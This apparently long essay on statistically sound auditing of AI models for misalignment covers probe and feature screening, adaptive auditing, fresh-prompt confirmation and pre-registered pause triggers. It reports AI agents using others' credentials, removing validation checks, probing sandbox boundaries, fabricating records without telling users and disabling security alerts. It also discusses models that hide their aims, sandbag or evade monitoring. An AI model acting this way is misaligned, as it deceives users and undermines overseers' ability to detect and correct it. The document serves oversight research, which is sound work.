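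If a reviewer hears only that someone found a prompt that sets off the deception probe, they don't know how many prompts were tried, so they can't tell which row applies. For a sound model, a hit would be fairly surprising after 500 random prompts but expected after 50,000.

A Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of attempts, doesn't solve this because it requires a known false-positive rate for each test. In a directed search, that rate rises as the auditor learns what the detector responds to. If a deception probe really detects words that are common in dishonest text, the search will lead to prompts full of those words.

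Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how badly unequal effort can distort a comparison. One published study reported that its method for getting a model to comply with harmful requests worked on 89% of them, against 31% for an older method. But the new method had 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the older method had a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each request 50 times on an early Llama model, without any special method, they succeeded on 83% of the requests.

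The average rate at which a detector fires doesn't determine how many prompts a search will find that set it off. Suppose a detector fires on 1% of a model's responses to a set of 100 prompts. If one prompt always sets it off and the others never do, trying each prompt 50 times will find that one prompt. If every prompt sets it off 1% of the time, the same search will find about 40.

Developers can forecast some of this for random prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt produces a given behaviour, and found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with sample size. If only 1 prompt in *n* has a probability above *Q*(*n*), then −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if *Q* is 0.01% at 100 prompts and 0.1% at 1,000, it should be about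 0.6% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten.

A prompt with a 2% chance of producing the behaviour would then be unremarkable in a sample of 100,000. The forecasts assume later prompts come from the same distribution as earlier ones, so they don't apply when an auditor adapts the prompts along the way.

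### Auditor agents

AI systems now do some of this searching. OpenAI gives what it calls auditor agents considerable compute to look for failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary use or too serious to wait for. The agents change a task or its environment, see how the model responds, and adjust their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and trying to cross the boundaries of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to recover lost data. In another case, a model fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

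Because these are descriptions of behaviour, they are much stronger evidence than a high probe score. But OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts it took to produce the behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how common it is or whether earlier models were any better.

When a finding exposes a gap in its existing tests, OpenAI validates the finding and turns it into a fixed evaluation for comparing models and testing mitigations. The comparison can be unfair even though every model faces the same tasks. Suppose two sound models each set off a detector on 1 prompt in 10,000, but on different prompts. If an auditor searches the first model for 50 prompts that reliably set off the detector and builds the evaluation from them, the first model will set off the detector on all 50 and the second probably on none. The second model will look far safer, although the two are equally good. The evaluation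 can show whether a developer has fixed those particular failures, but a fair comparison would need prompts from an equal search of both models.

### Betting against the model

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what an auditor can conclude after choosing each test based on earlier results and stopping at any time. They set up two opposing null hypotheses.

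The model's null is that no sufficiently common subgroup of inputs has an average score below a threshold *q*. In symbols, every subgroup *S* that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs has

*V*(*S*) ≥ *q*

where *V*(*S*) is the model's average score on that subgroup, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. If the auditor rejects this hypothesis, the model has a failure mode.

The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search will succeed, meaning that from some point within the first *m* tests onwards, every subgroup the auditor picks has an average score below *q*. If the auditor rejects it, the model has passed that particular audit. This second hypothesis is necessary because failing to reject the first proves little, since the auditor may have been looking in the wrong places.

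The test of the model's null is an e-process, like the bets on z-scores at successive checkpoints. The auditor starts with one unit of money, picks a subgroup, draws a random input from it and scores the response. Each result multiplies the money by

(probability of the result if accuracy is *q* − δ) / (probability of the result if accuracy is *q*)

With *q* at 85% and δ at 25 percentage points, a wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. The auditor rejects the model's null at the 5% level when the money reaches 20, and four wrong answers in a row would be enough. In a subgroup where the true accuracy is 60%, reaching 20 typically takes about 16 cases.

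If the model's null hypothesis is true, accuracy is at least 85% on every subgroup the auditor may pick, so no choice makes the bet profitable on average. The auditor can therefore follow any hunch without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. Every right answer costs the auditor 29% of the money, so unsuccessful searches automatically count against the auditor. Reporting only the prompt that worked would omit those losses.

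Zhou and colleagues also tested two refinements. One updates the guess about how badly the model does instead of fixing δ. The other spreads the initial money over many possible starting times, so that early losses don't ruin an auditor who needs a while to find the weak spot.

For the auditor's null, they prove that no valid test can do better than chance before the *m*th case, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find something. From the *m*th case on, the auditor bets the other way, that accuracy is above *q*. At most one of the two hypotheses can be true, so each test can use the full 5% significance level.

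If the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failure mode eventually whenever one exists, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as *m* grows, and passing the audit means the model has no failure mode. This result requires an unlimited budget, and with a finite one, whether the model passes depends on how good the auditor is.

### Conclusions from 20 cases

Zhou and colleagues report that their method can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Their main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. They simulated right and wrong answers instead of running a real model, and made the simulated model worse at chemistry by varying amounts. The threshold was 85%, the minimum subgroup size was 5%, and each audit could use up to 250 questions.

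The adaptive auditor was a small set of neural networks that predicted, from the text of a question, whether the model would get it wrong. It had far more power than auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance, and the version with both refinements did best. When there was no failure mode, no method falsely reported one. An auditor that already knew the location of the failure needed 15 to 25 questions, so a figure near 20 is best read as what a very well-informed search can achieve.

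When the audit plans were fixed in advance, models often passed even if they were bad at chemistry. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for evidence of general robustness. A developer who wants a good result could hire a weak auditor.

A second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories without access to the category scores.

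These failures were all common. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions in the first experiment, and 11 of the 28 categories fell below the threshold in the second. Misalignment could be far rarer. If a model behaves deceptively on 1 prompt in 10,000, it will still be honest on 99.8% of a subgroup that contains 5% of all prompts, including every prompt that triggers deception. The model's null could therefore be true even though the model is sometimes deceptive.

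The developer could choose a much smaller ε, but the auditor would then have to know that each subgroup makes up that share of the model's use and draw from it at random. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when the auditor or a language model writes the prompts. A failure found with such prompts may belong to a subgroup rarer than ε, and a pass applies only to the kinds of prompts the auditor generated.

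### Rules for a search that can set off the trigger

The simplest safeguard is to search a reference model with the same effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends keeping tasks, scoring and budget fixed when comparing models, although it leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment. Searching equally hard is easier with AI auditors than with human ones, who remember what they found last time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes running many agents in parallel from identical starting states.

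A single reference model provides little evidence, however. If the new model and the reference are both sound products of the same process, there is a 50% chance that the detector is easier to set off on the new one. Extra searches can't replace the 19 sound runs that the rank test needs. The detector may also make more mistakes on one model's text than on the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is 80% accurate on two equally unsafe systems but reports failure rates of 46% and 60%.

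The developer should also log every attempt, including those the auditor abandoned. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report attempts, retries, tokens, time and cost. Chouldechova and colleagues found that outsiders often can't correct an unfair comparison afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records. The developer should mark in the log which flags came from deliberate searching. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that about 1,000 internal conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were trying to provoke the model. Counting those as ordinary flags would make a company look worse the more it tested its model.

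Even with a complete log, one hit in 500 random prompts is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. A hit from a directed search is a reason to suspect a class of prompts, such as those in which the model reports on its own unfinished work. The developer can then write a description of the class, draw 500 new prompts from it without looking at their scores, and count the hits. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on automated investigators, describes varying features of the input one at a time to see which ones affect the behaviour, which would help to define the class.

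This allows the developer to state the trigger as a rate. Suppose the developer promises to pause if the deception probe fires on more than 1% of the prompts in any suspected class. 500 fresh prompts will produce ten or more hits 3% of the time if the true rate is exactly 1%, and 93% of the time if it is 3%. Each class is a separate test, so if the search can produce up to 20 of them, the threshold has to rise from ten hits to 13 to keep the overall chance of a false trigger at or below 5%.

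The hit rate depends on how the auditor defines the class of prompts. A class of close variations on the original prompt will give a high rate on prompts that nobody sends, while a very broad class will give a low rate even if there is a real problem. The developer should report the class's share of real use alongside the hit rate. If the probe fires on 5% of a class that makes up a thousandth of all requests, hits from that class account for 1 in 20,000 of all requests.

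Developers already publish figures in this form for other problems. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI's safety report for the model, estimates from the previous model's conversations that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs.

### When one case is enough

A rate is the wrong measure for some behaviours. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server, one instance is enough to act on, whether or not it happens on more than 1% of prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high, and that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries would occur 100,000 times a day.

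Anyone relying on flag rates also has to assume that a model's behavior on ordinary prompts is informative about its behavior on dangerous ones. A model that hides its aims could behave perfectly on routine tasks and misbehave only when it has a good opportunity. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review of OpenAI's evidence about that model, objects strongly to drawing conclusions about alignment from flag rates on mundane tasks. The objection is a good one, because a low rate on 50,000 coding tasks is weak evidence about what a model would do if it could disable its own monitoring.

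After a real incident, knowing how often such behavior occurs can add little. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an episode in which OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites and researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI had to explain the episode regardless of what share of its agents' tasks it represented. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, the company then called for standards on sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

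Letting a single case trigger the commitment only makes sense when that case is a verified action, and a detector firing isn't one. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testers can use a search as an "existence proof", which doesn't require knowing how often the behavior occurs. For example, a transcript of a model sending its weights to a server proves that the model can do this. But if a deception feature scores 10 on some prompt, that proves only that the feature can reach 10, and with 32,768 features a determined auditor will find many such prompts in any model.

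A single-case trigger should specify what the auditor may not do, such as instruct the model to misbehave. Almost any model may comply if the auditor tells it to play a rogue AI, and Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for a behaviour can turn up instances too rare ever to occur in practice. The trigger should also specify whether the model's reasons count. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's request not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. This would have set off a trigger defined as "the model disables monitoring" but not one defined as "the model tries to escape oversight".

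For actions on such a list, searching older models equally hard can show whether the new model is worse, but a similar result doesn't make the new model safe. If every earlier model would also have taken the action after enough attempts, none of them is safe in that respect. Anyone who promises to stop if a single case is found should expect a thorough search to find one, and should be willing to stop when it does.

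## Confirming a flagged signal on fresh evidence

A broad search for suspicious signals easily produces flags, so each flag is weak evidence. The usual remedy is to treat the search as a screen, then test any signal it flags on data that wasn't used to find it.

### Screening first, then testing the survivors

Suppose the hypothetical developer screens the 32,768 features at one checkpoint and keeps every feature with a p-value below 0.001. If nothing is wrong, about 33 features survive by chance. The developer then runs 500 new prompts and tests only the survivors, each at a level of

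0.05 / 33 ≈ 0.0015

which takes a z-score of 2.97. The chance that any candidate without a signal passes is at most 5%.

This works because the new prompts are independent of the old ones. Once screening ends, the list of candidates is fixed, and Bonferroni's proof applies to that list whatever its length. The developer could have drawn it up using a knockoff selection, an auditor's hunch or even a badly calibrated screen, because only the confirming test has to be valid. But each set of new prompts gives this protection only once. If some candidates narrowly fail and the developer draws another 500 prompts for them, the extra round needs its own share of the 5%.

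The table compares designs for a feature whose true shift is 4 standard errors with 500 prompts.

| Design | Prompts | Chance of catching the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, all features | 500 | 25% |
| Two stages, splitting the same prompts | 250 + 250 | 18% |
| Two stages, with new prompts | 500 + 500 | 70% |
| One stage, all features | 1,000 | 84% |

Most of the apparent gain from confirmation over the original test comes from the extra prompts. A single Bonferroni test on all 1,000 prompts catches more than the two-stage design, because the two-stage design uses the first 500 only to choose which signals to retest. Splitting an existing set of 500 prompts is also worse than running one test on all 500.

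The two-stage design depends less on the far tail of the reference distribution. If the true standard deviation of the z-scores is 1.2 instead of 1, the one-stage test averages 1.65 false flags at a checkpoint. The two-stage test starts with about 164 candidates, up from 33 when the standard deviation is 1, but wrongly confirms an average of only 0.35 of them. The two-stage design also makes it practical to shuffle the labels separately for each feature, because a p-value of 0.0015 needs 659 shuffles, whereas testing all the features needs 655,359.

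If the developer repeats this procedure at 40 checkpoints, they have to divide the 5% among all the confirming tests. Each candidate then needs a z-score of about 3.96, and the chance of catching the shift at a given checkpoint falls from 70% to 42%. Using 1,000 new prompts for each confirmation instead of 500 raises that chance to 78%.

### Why the first score is too high

A feature passes the screen partly because of its true shift and partly because chance pushed its score up. Features that chance pushed down are missing from the list, so the scores on the list are too high on average. For a true shift of μ and a threshold of *t*, the average score among the features that pass is

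μ + φ(*t* − μ) / Φ(μ − *t*)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it.

| True shift | Average score if it passes the screen | Average score on 500 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.32 | 4 |

On the screening data, a pure fluke looks almost as strong as a feature with a true shift of 2. The new prompts separate them because the developer didn't choose the features for their scores on those prompts. Estimates of the shift's size should report only the new score.

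The inflation can also lead a developer to run too few new prompts. A feature that scored 3.6 seems to have a 74% chance of passing a confirmation threshold of 2.97, but if its true shift is 2, the chance is 17%. A failed confirmation is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no signal, unless the developer has run enough prompts to detect a shift much smaller than the one first measured.

### What each check can rule out

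New prompts are the cheapest form of fresh evidence. Other checks cost more and rule out different mistakes.

| Check | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | A fluke in the choice of prompts | A real but harmless difference |
| New random seeds | A fluke in the responses the model happened to give | A real but harmless difference |
| A separately trained detector | A quirk of one probe or autoencoder | A flaw that both detectors share |
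| Changing the feature inside the model | A feature that carries information but has no effect | A feature with a harmless effect |
| Observing the behaviour | A signal with no consequences | An accident or a misread instruction |

Suppose a flagged feature responds to fiction about deception, and the audit prompts contain more of this fiction than the benign prompts do. New prompts from the same source will have the same imbalance, so the feature will pass the confirmation test. It will also pass with new seeds, and a second autoencoder may well have a similar feature. Each repetition makes it more certain that the feature's activation differs between the two sets of prompts, but no more likely that the model is deceptive.

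### One vaccine signal in ten

Vaccine safety surveillance shows how often this problem arises in practice. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink checks the medical records of about nine million people every week for signs that a vaccine is causing harm. Yih, Kulldorff and colleagues (2011) reviewed three years of this work in *Active Surveillance for Adverse Events*. The programme monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each, all chosen beforehand, using sequential tests that account for repeated looks at the data.

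Ten signals appeared. One held up when investigated, and the other nine were spurious. The one that held up linked a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox to seizures caused by fever, and it led to a change in national vaccination policy.

Chance probably explains few of the nine false signals. With 25 to 35 vaccine-outcome pairs and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, one or two would have been normal. Yih and colleagues list chance as one cause among several, alongside inaccurate background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, miscoded diagnoses and changes over time in how doctors recorded illnesses. Most of these correspond to faults in the developer's reference. Another year of records with the same faults would have confirmed some of the spurious signals.

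The programme was still worth running, since it found a real risk and investigators dismissed the false signals internally. A developer should perhaps expect a worse ratio of false signals to real ones, because nobody can look up whether a model is misaligned the way doctors can look up whether a child had a seizure.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, carried out a much larger search than the hypothetical developer's. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Their autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, which they reduced to ten:

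1. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after training it on bad answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose across nine misaligned versions. They kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations as it runs. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers.
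3. They steered with each of the 40 as strongly as possible while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

Subtracting these ten features from misaligned models made the models less misaligned. The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was number 10 in the original ranking.

Each of the three cuts keeps the top of a ranking and has no significance test with an error rate, so the procedure would have returned ten features from any pair of models. The evidence is how strongly the ten affect behaviour. The ranking and the steering also used the same 44 prompts. This is less serious than testing the same averages twice, because a feature whose activation rose by chance is not especially likely to make a model malicious when added. Still, the effects of the best ten out of 1,000 are probably somewhat inflated.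 Steering with 1,000 features drawn at random from the 2.1 million would have shown how often an arbitrary feature affects behaviour as strongly.

Wang and colleagues partly checked their result on other data by repeating the ranking with examples from the training sets in place of the 44 prompts. Eight of the ten features were again in the top 1,000, where a randomly chosen feature would appear about once in 2,100 tries. This rules out a fluke of the prompts, but the models were the same, so it doesn't test whether the result holds for newly trained models.

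The toxic persona feature seems promising as an early warning. Its change in activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the kinds of training data in the main comparison. It also rose in models whose training data was only 5% bad, though they still scored 0% on the misalignment test. But the feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. It separates those jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. If a developer's new audit prompts contain more role-play, the feature's activation would therefore rise even in an aligned model.

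Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a language model could grade it easily, and the training that caused it was short and narrow. A developer who screens a long reinforcement learning run for unknown problems has none of these advantages.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same test to open models, steering aligned models towards a feature and misaligned models away from it. For each promising feature, it uses the steering strength that gives the highest misalignment rate, again with at most 10% incoherent answers. This adds another selection step, which makes the chosen strength look more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing the strength using only the incoherence rate. A developer who wants the most effective strength should measure its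 effect again on new prompts.

### Features in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic runs similar searches on models before releasing them. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its published safety assessment of that model, was the first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. Anthropic compared the model's features during training to track how the model came to recognise that it was being tested.

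Anthropic's interpretability team reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. For Claude Opus 4.6, the team used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. An Anthropic Fellows project compares models with different architectures, and Anthropic warns that a single comparison can also surface thousands of features.

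For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). It sampled transcripts during training, kept those above the 99th percentile of activation, grouped them and had people read them. About 1% of transcripts lie above the 99th percentile for any feature in any model, so the percentile sets the amount of reading and is not an error rate for misalignment. The reading is the confirming test. This makes the result easier to interpret than a bare score, but its error rate depends on the readers.

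A confirmation can also go out of date as training continues. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic ran its feature analyses on early versions of the model and that a feature's effects can change during later training. A developer who confirms a suspicious feature by steering with it at checkpoint 20 should repeat the test at checkpoint 40 before relying on the result for a release decision.

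### Differences that the method creates

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models, here an original model and a further-trained version of it, so researchers don't have to match up separate lists. Each feature *j* has a single activation *f*ⱼ but two directions, one for each model. If its direction in the original model shrinks to zero, researchers have taken the feature to exist only in the further-trained model. Such a feature would be an obvious candidate for a misalignment trigger.

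Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of these apparently new features were artefacts. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with the version trained for chat. A standard crosscoder classed 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model. The cause of the error was the penalty that the crosscoder minimises during training, which for each feature is

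*f*ⱼ × (‖**d**ⱼ(base)‖ + ‖**d**ⱼ(chat)‖)

where the **d**s are the feature's two directions. The penalty falls whenever a direction gets shorter. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, the crosscoder may therefore shrink its direction there to zero. It can also represent the same concept in the base model by a different combination of features, so that a shared concept looks like a new one.

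To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues calculated the multiple of each supposedly new feature that best fits the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means only the chat model has the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated this ratio twice, once for the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and once for what the reconstruction missed. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one of these two tests.

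Replication would not have exposed the mistake. Minder and colleagues calculated the ratios on 50 million tokens, so the cause was not a lack of data, and they found similar effects in crosscoders that other researchers had trained independently. A separately trained detector is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first one's fault.

The remedy was a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and doesn't penalise the length of the directions. Most of the features it classed as new were genuinely specific to the chat model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) has since adopted this design for the same reason.

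Minder and colleagues confirmed the result by adding groups of features to the base model's activations, feeding these into the later layers of the chat model, and measuring how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features that seemed most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens tested, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the features that seemed most specific did no better than the rest. The study covers the middle layers of small models, and even the improved method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model has begun to use in different places.

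### Changing the feature inside the model

Intervening on a feature is a stronger check than computing another average because it tests what the feature does. Suppose that two features always rise and fall together in ordinary text, but only one of them affects the model's answer. Any score calculated from ordinary text will be the same for both, but steering with each feature will show which one affects the answer.

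Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention pushes the activations in a direction along which ordinary text never varies, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. What they recommend calculating instead is

α = E[Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*)]

where *H* is the model's activations, Δ(*H*) is the change that the intervention makes to them, and ∇*F* measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. The formula predicts the effect of a small change, and computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

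The study selected features using 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on a separate 1,755, across four language models. When single features were switched off, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe was right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. This was partly because the probe read only the final token and often predicted no effect, which counted as an error. The formula's predictions broke down under very strong steering.

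The formula could be a good way for the hypothetical developer to choose which of 33 candidates to investigate first. But it requires a specific output, such as the probability of a false answer, and someone searching for an unknown kind of misalignment doesn't know which output to use.

Interventions are also where screening saves the most work, because the developer has to run the model again for every feature. Suppose that a judge rates each steered response as misaligned or not, and the developer wants to know the misalignment rate to within 5 percentage points. Asiaee gives a simple formula for the number of runs,

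*n* ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin and δ is the permitted chance of error. Asiaee warns that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic for whichever component looks best, and suggests a Bonferroni correction as one remedy. With 33 candidates and a total error rate of 5%, the developer needs about 1,440 runs each, or 47,000 altogether. Testing all 32,768 features this way would take about 92 million.

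Asiaee's betting method can greatly reduce the number of runs needed when results vary little. In one test on GPT-2 small, it needed 102 runs, while a simpler method needed 1,875.

The conclusion still depends on the intervention. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed part of an image classifier and checked whether the compressed version reacted to internal changes as the original did. The best version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being altered, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A developer who claims that a feature "causes deception" should therefore specify how strongly they changed it and on which prompts. Asiaee also points out that a precise estimate doesn't show that the metric measures what researchers care about. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature makes it sound like a comic villain, which shows what the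 feature can do to the model but not that the unsteered model has villainous aims.

### Evidence that people will act on

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that even very good evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to persuade people to take expensive action. One of his examples is a deception probe that fires more when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. Researchers might find this alarming, but the people who would have to withdraw the model can't check it for themselves. Greenblatt thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and that they may not act even then.

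He still sees uses for internal detectors. They can help researchers find inputs on which a model does something plainly bad, though he warns against searching too hard, since enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. He says they can also trigger existing, well-enforced commitments. A developer who has promised to pause when a detector passes a confirmed threshold doesn't have to persuade anyone afterwards, but still has to persuade people to make the promise, and to keep it when a pause is expensive and the model has done nothing visibly wrong.

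The strongest reply, from the LessWrong discussion of *To be legible*, is that researchers can use detectors and behavioural evidence together. If a probe for deceptive reasoning works well, researchers can investigate when it fires, and will either turn the signal into evidence that others can understand or learn that it was a false positive. Most flags should be handled this way, but the reply doesn't cover a signal that passes every statistical check when nobody finds any bad behaviour. Either a harmless feature or a model that misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity would produce that result, and researchers can't rely on behavioural tests to tell which it is. In a separate post on alignment assessments, a Redwood Research author is unsure whether current techniques would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model in about a year.

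Another commenter compares probes with recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who has no outward symptoms because they know from experience what the pattern in such a recording means. People could come to trust internal detectors in the same way if the detectors' flags repeatedly led to misbehaviour that people could verify. Ten verified flags in a row would give 95% confidence that at least 74% of such flags are genuine, and 59 in a row would raise the 74% to 95%. Greenblatt expects people would want many cases in production models before relying on internal evidence alone.

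Until a detector has such a record, a confirmed signal without any matching behaviour probably warrants some response short of withdrawing the model. The developer can reasonably restrict what the model may do while the investigation continues, which is much less disruptive than a withdrawal if the detector turns out to have been responding to fiction.

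## Registering in advance which signals count toward the commitment

Even after a signal passes a fresh test, someone has to decide whether it counts toward the commitment. A developer who decides this after seeing the score can find a reason to count it or to dismiss it. The usual safeguard is a registration, a dated and fixed record of the tests, thresholds and consequences, written before the developer sees any results.

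### What published frameworks commit to

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly attach duties to capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards as research categories, separate from the tracked categories that carry these thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misalignment must provide.

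*All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) compares OpenAI's framework with those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an affirmative case identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's framework has "alert thresholds" at which governance bodies review the company's response plan, but these thresholds indicate that a model may be close to a dangerous capability.

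An affirmative case resembles a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer can cite probe results in such an argument without promising to stop at any particular score.

None of these provisions specifies a probe or feature, a score at which training must stop, or an acceptable false-alarm rate. OpenAI's misalignment flags and monitoring alerts come closest, but the flags only inform a judgement, and the company hasn't published the scores behind the alerts. Developers may have unpublished internal rules. They also revise their frameworks, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes, so a reviewer should check the version in force when a run starts.

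Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and correcting misalignment, relies on judgement to decide which warning signs call for a reaction. A sign qualifies if it leads well-informed experts to believe that the model is less aligned than expected, or that there is a non-negligible chance of severe misalignment. The essay adds that these judgements have to take account of competition and regulation. This is realistic, but it means that evidence that would normally lead to a pause might not do so when a rival has just released a better model. Registering signals in advance gives up some of this flexibility so that outsiders can predict the response.

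### What drug trials fix in advance

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial's protocol names a primary endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug worked, and secondary endpoints that support or extend the result. Exploratory endpoints can suggest further research, but a company can't use them to claim that the drug works. Without this division, a company could measure 20 outcomes and claim a benefit from whichever one looked good by chance.

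ICH E9, the international guideline on clinical trial statistics, recommends a single primary endpoint in most trials. Under the guideline, changing that endpoint after researchers learn which patients received the drug is almost always unacceptable.

US Food and Drug Administration guidance lets companies test endpoints in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, if they stop at the first failure. The chance of any false positive stays at 5%, because a false positive requires wrongly passing the earliest endpoint on which the drug has no effect. This method does little for a misalignment trigger, because later signals are tested only if the first one flags, and that flag already causes the pause.

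A drug company hopes for a positive result, so regulators guard mainly against false positives. But a developer who has promised to pause would usually prefer a negative result, and can get one by using a test too weak to detect anything. The developer's registration should therefore state the smallest real change the test is meant to detect and how often it will detect it.

### Three tiers of signals

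The hypothetical developer can divide its signals in much the same way.

| Tier | Signals | Result of a flag | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 20 probes | A confirmation test and, if the signal passes, a pause | At most a 5% chance of a false pause per run |
| Investigation | 200 features related to deception | Staff read the relevant transcripts within five working days | 10% false discovery rate at each checkpoint |
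| Exploratory | The other 32,568 features and any prompts that auditors find | An entry in the log | None |

Only a binding signal can force the developer to pause. The registration sets a minimum, so the developer can still pause for any other reason, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment.

Gao proposes eight fields to fill in for any claim about an activation monitor, and most of them belong in a registration. The eight fields are the target, the information visible to a text-only monitor, the identity of the cases (so that near-copies can't appear in both calibration and test data), the timing of the score, the alarm unit, the comparator, the calibration method and the cost. The comparator is the best monitor the developer could build from visible text alone. Recording it matters because a developer that could get the same warning from transcripts has little reason to commit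 to acting on a probe that outsiders find harder to check.

A trigger also needs entries for what happens after an alarm. This is what the hypothetical developer might write for its binding tier, with rises measured in units of each probe's spread across single prompts:

| Entry | Registered rule |
|---|---|
| Family | 20 named probes at 40 checkpoints, or 800 tests |
| Alarm unit | One training run |
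| Checkpoint schedule | 40 checkpoints at stated training steps |
| Reference | Each probe's average at the same checkpoint in a named list of earlier sound runs |
| Null hypothesis | The average is no more than 0.31 above the reference |
| Screening threshold | 0.31 above the reference on the 500 standard prompts |
| Confirmation test | 0.44 above the reference on 1,000 sealed prompts, within 24 hours |
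| Error budget | 2% for harmless differences between runs, 2% for chance in the prompts, 1% for signals added later |
| Power | A 97% chance of confirming a true rise of 0.5 at a single checkpoint |
| Missing scores | A missing score counts as a screening flag |
| Consequence | Training stops within 24 hours of confirmation |
| Restart | The developer states a likely cause in writing, and a reviewer agrees that the next run addresses it |

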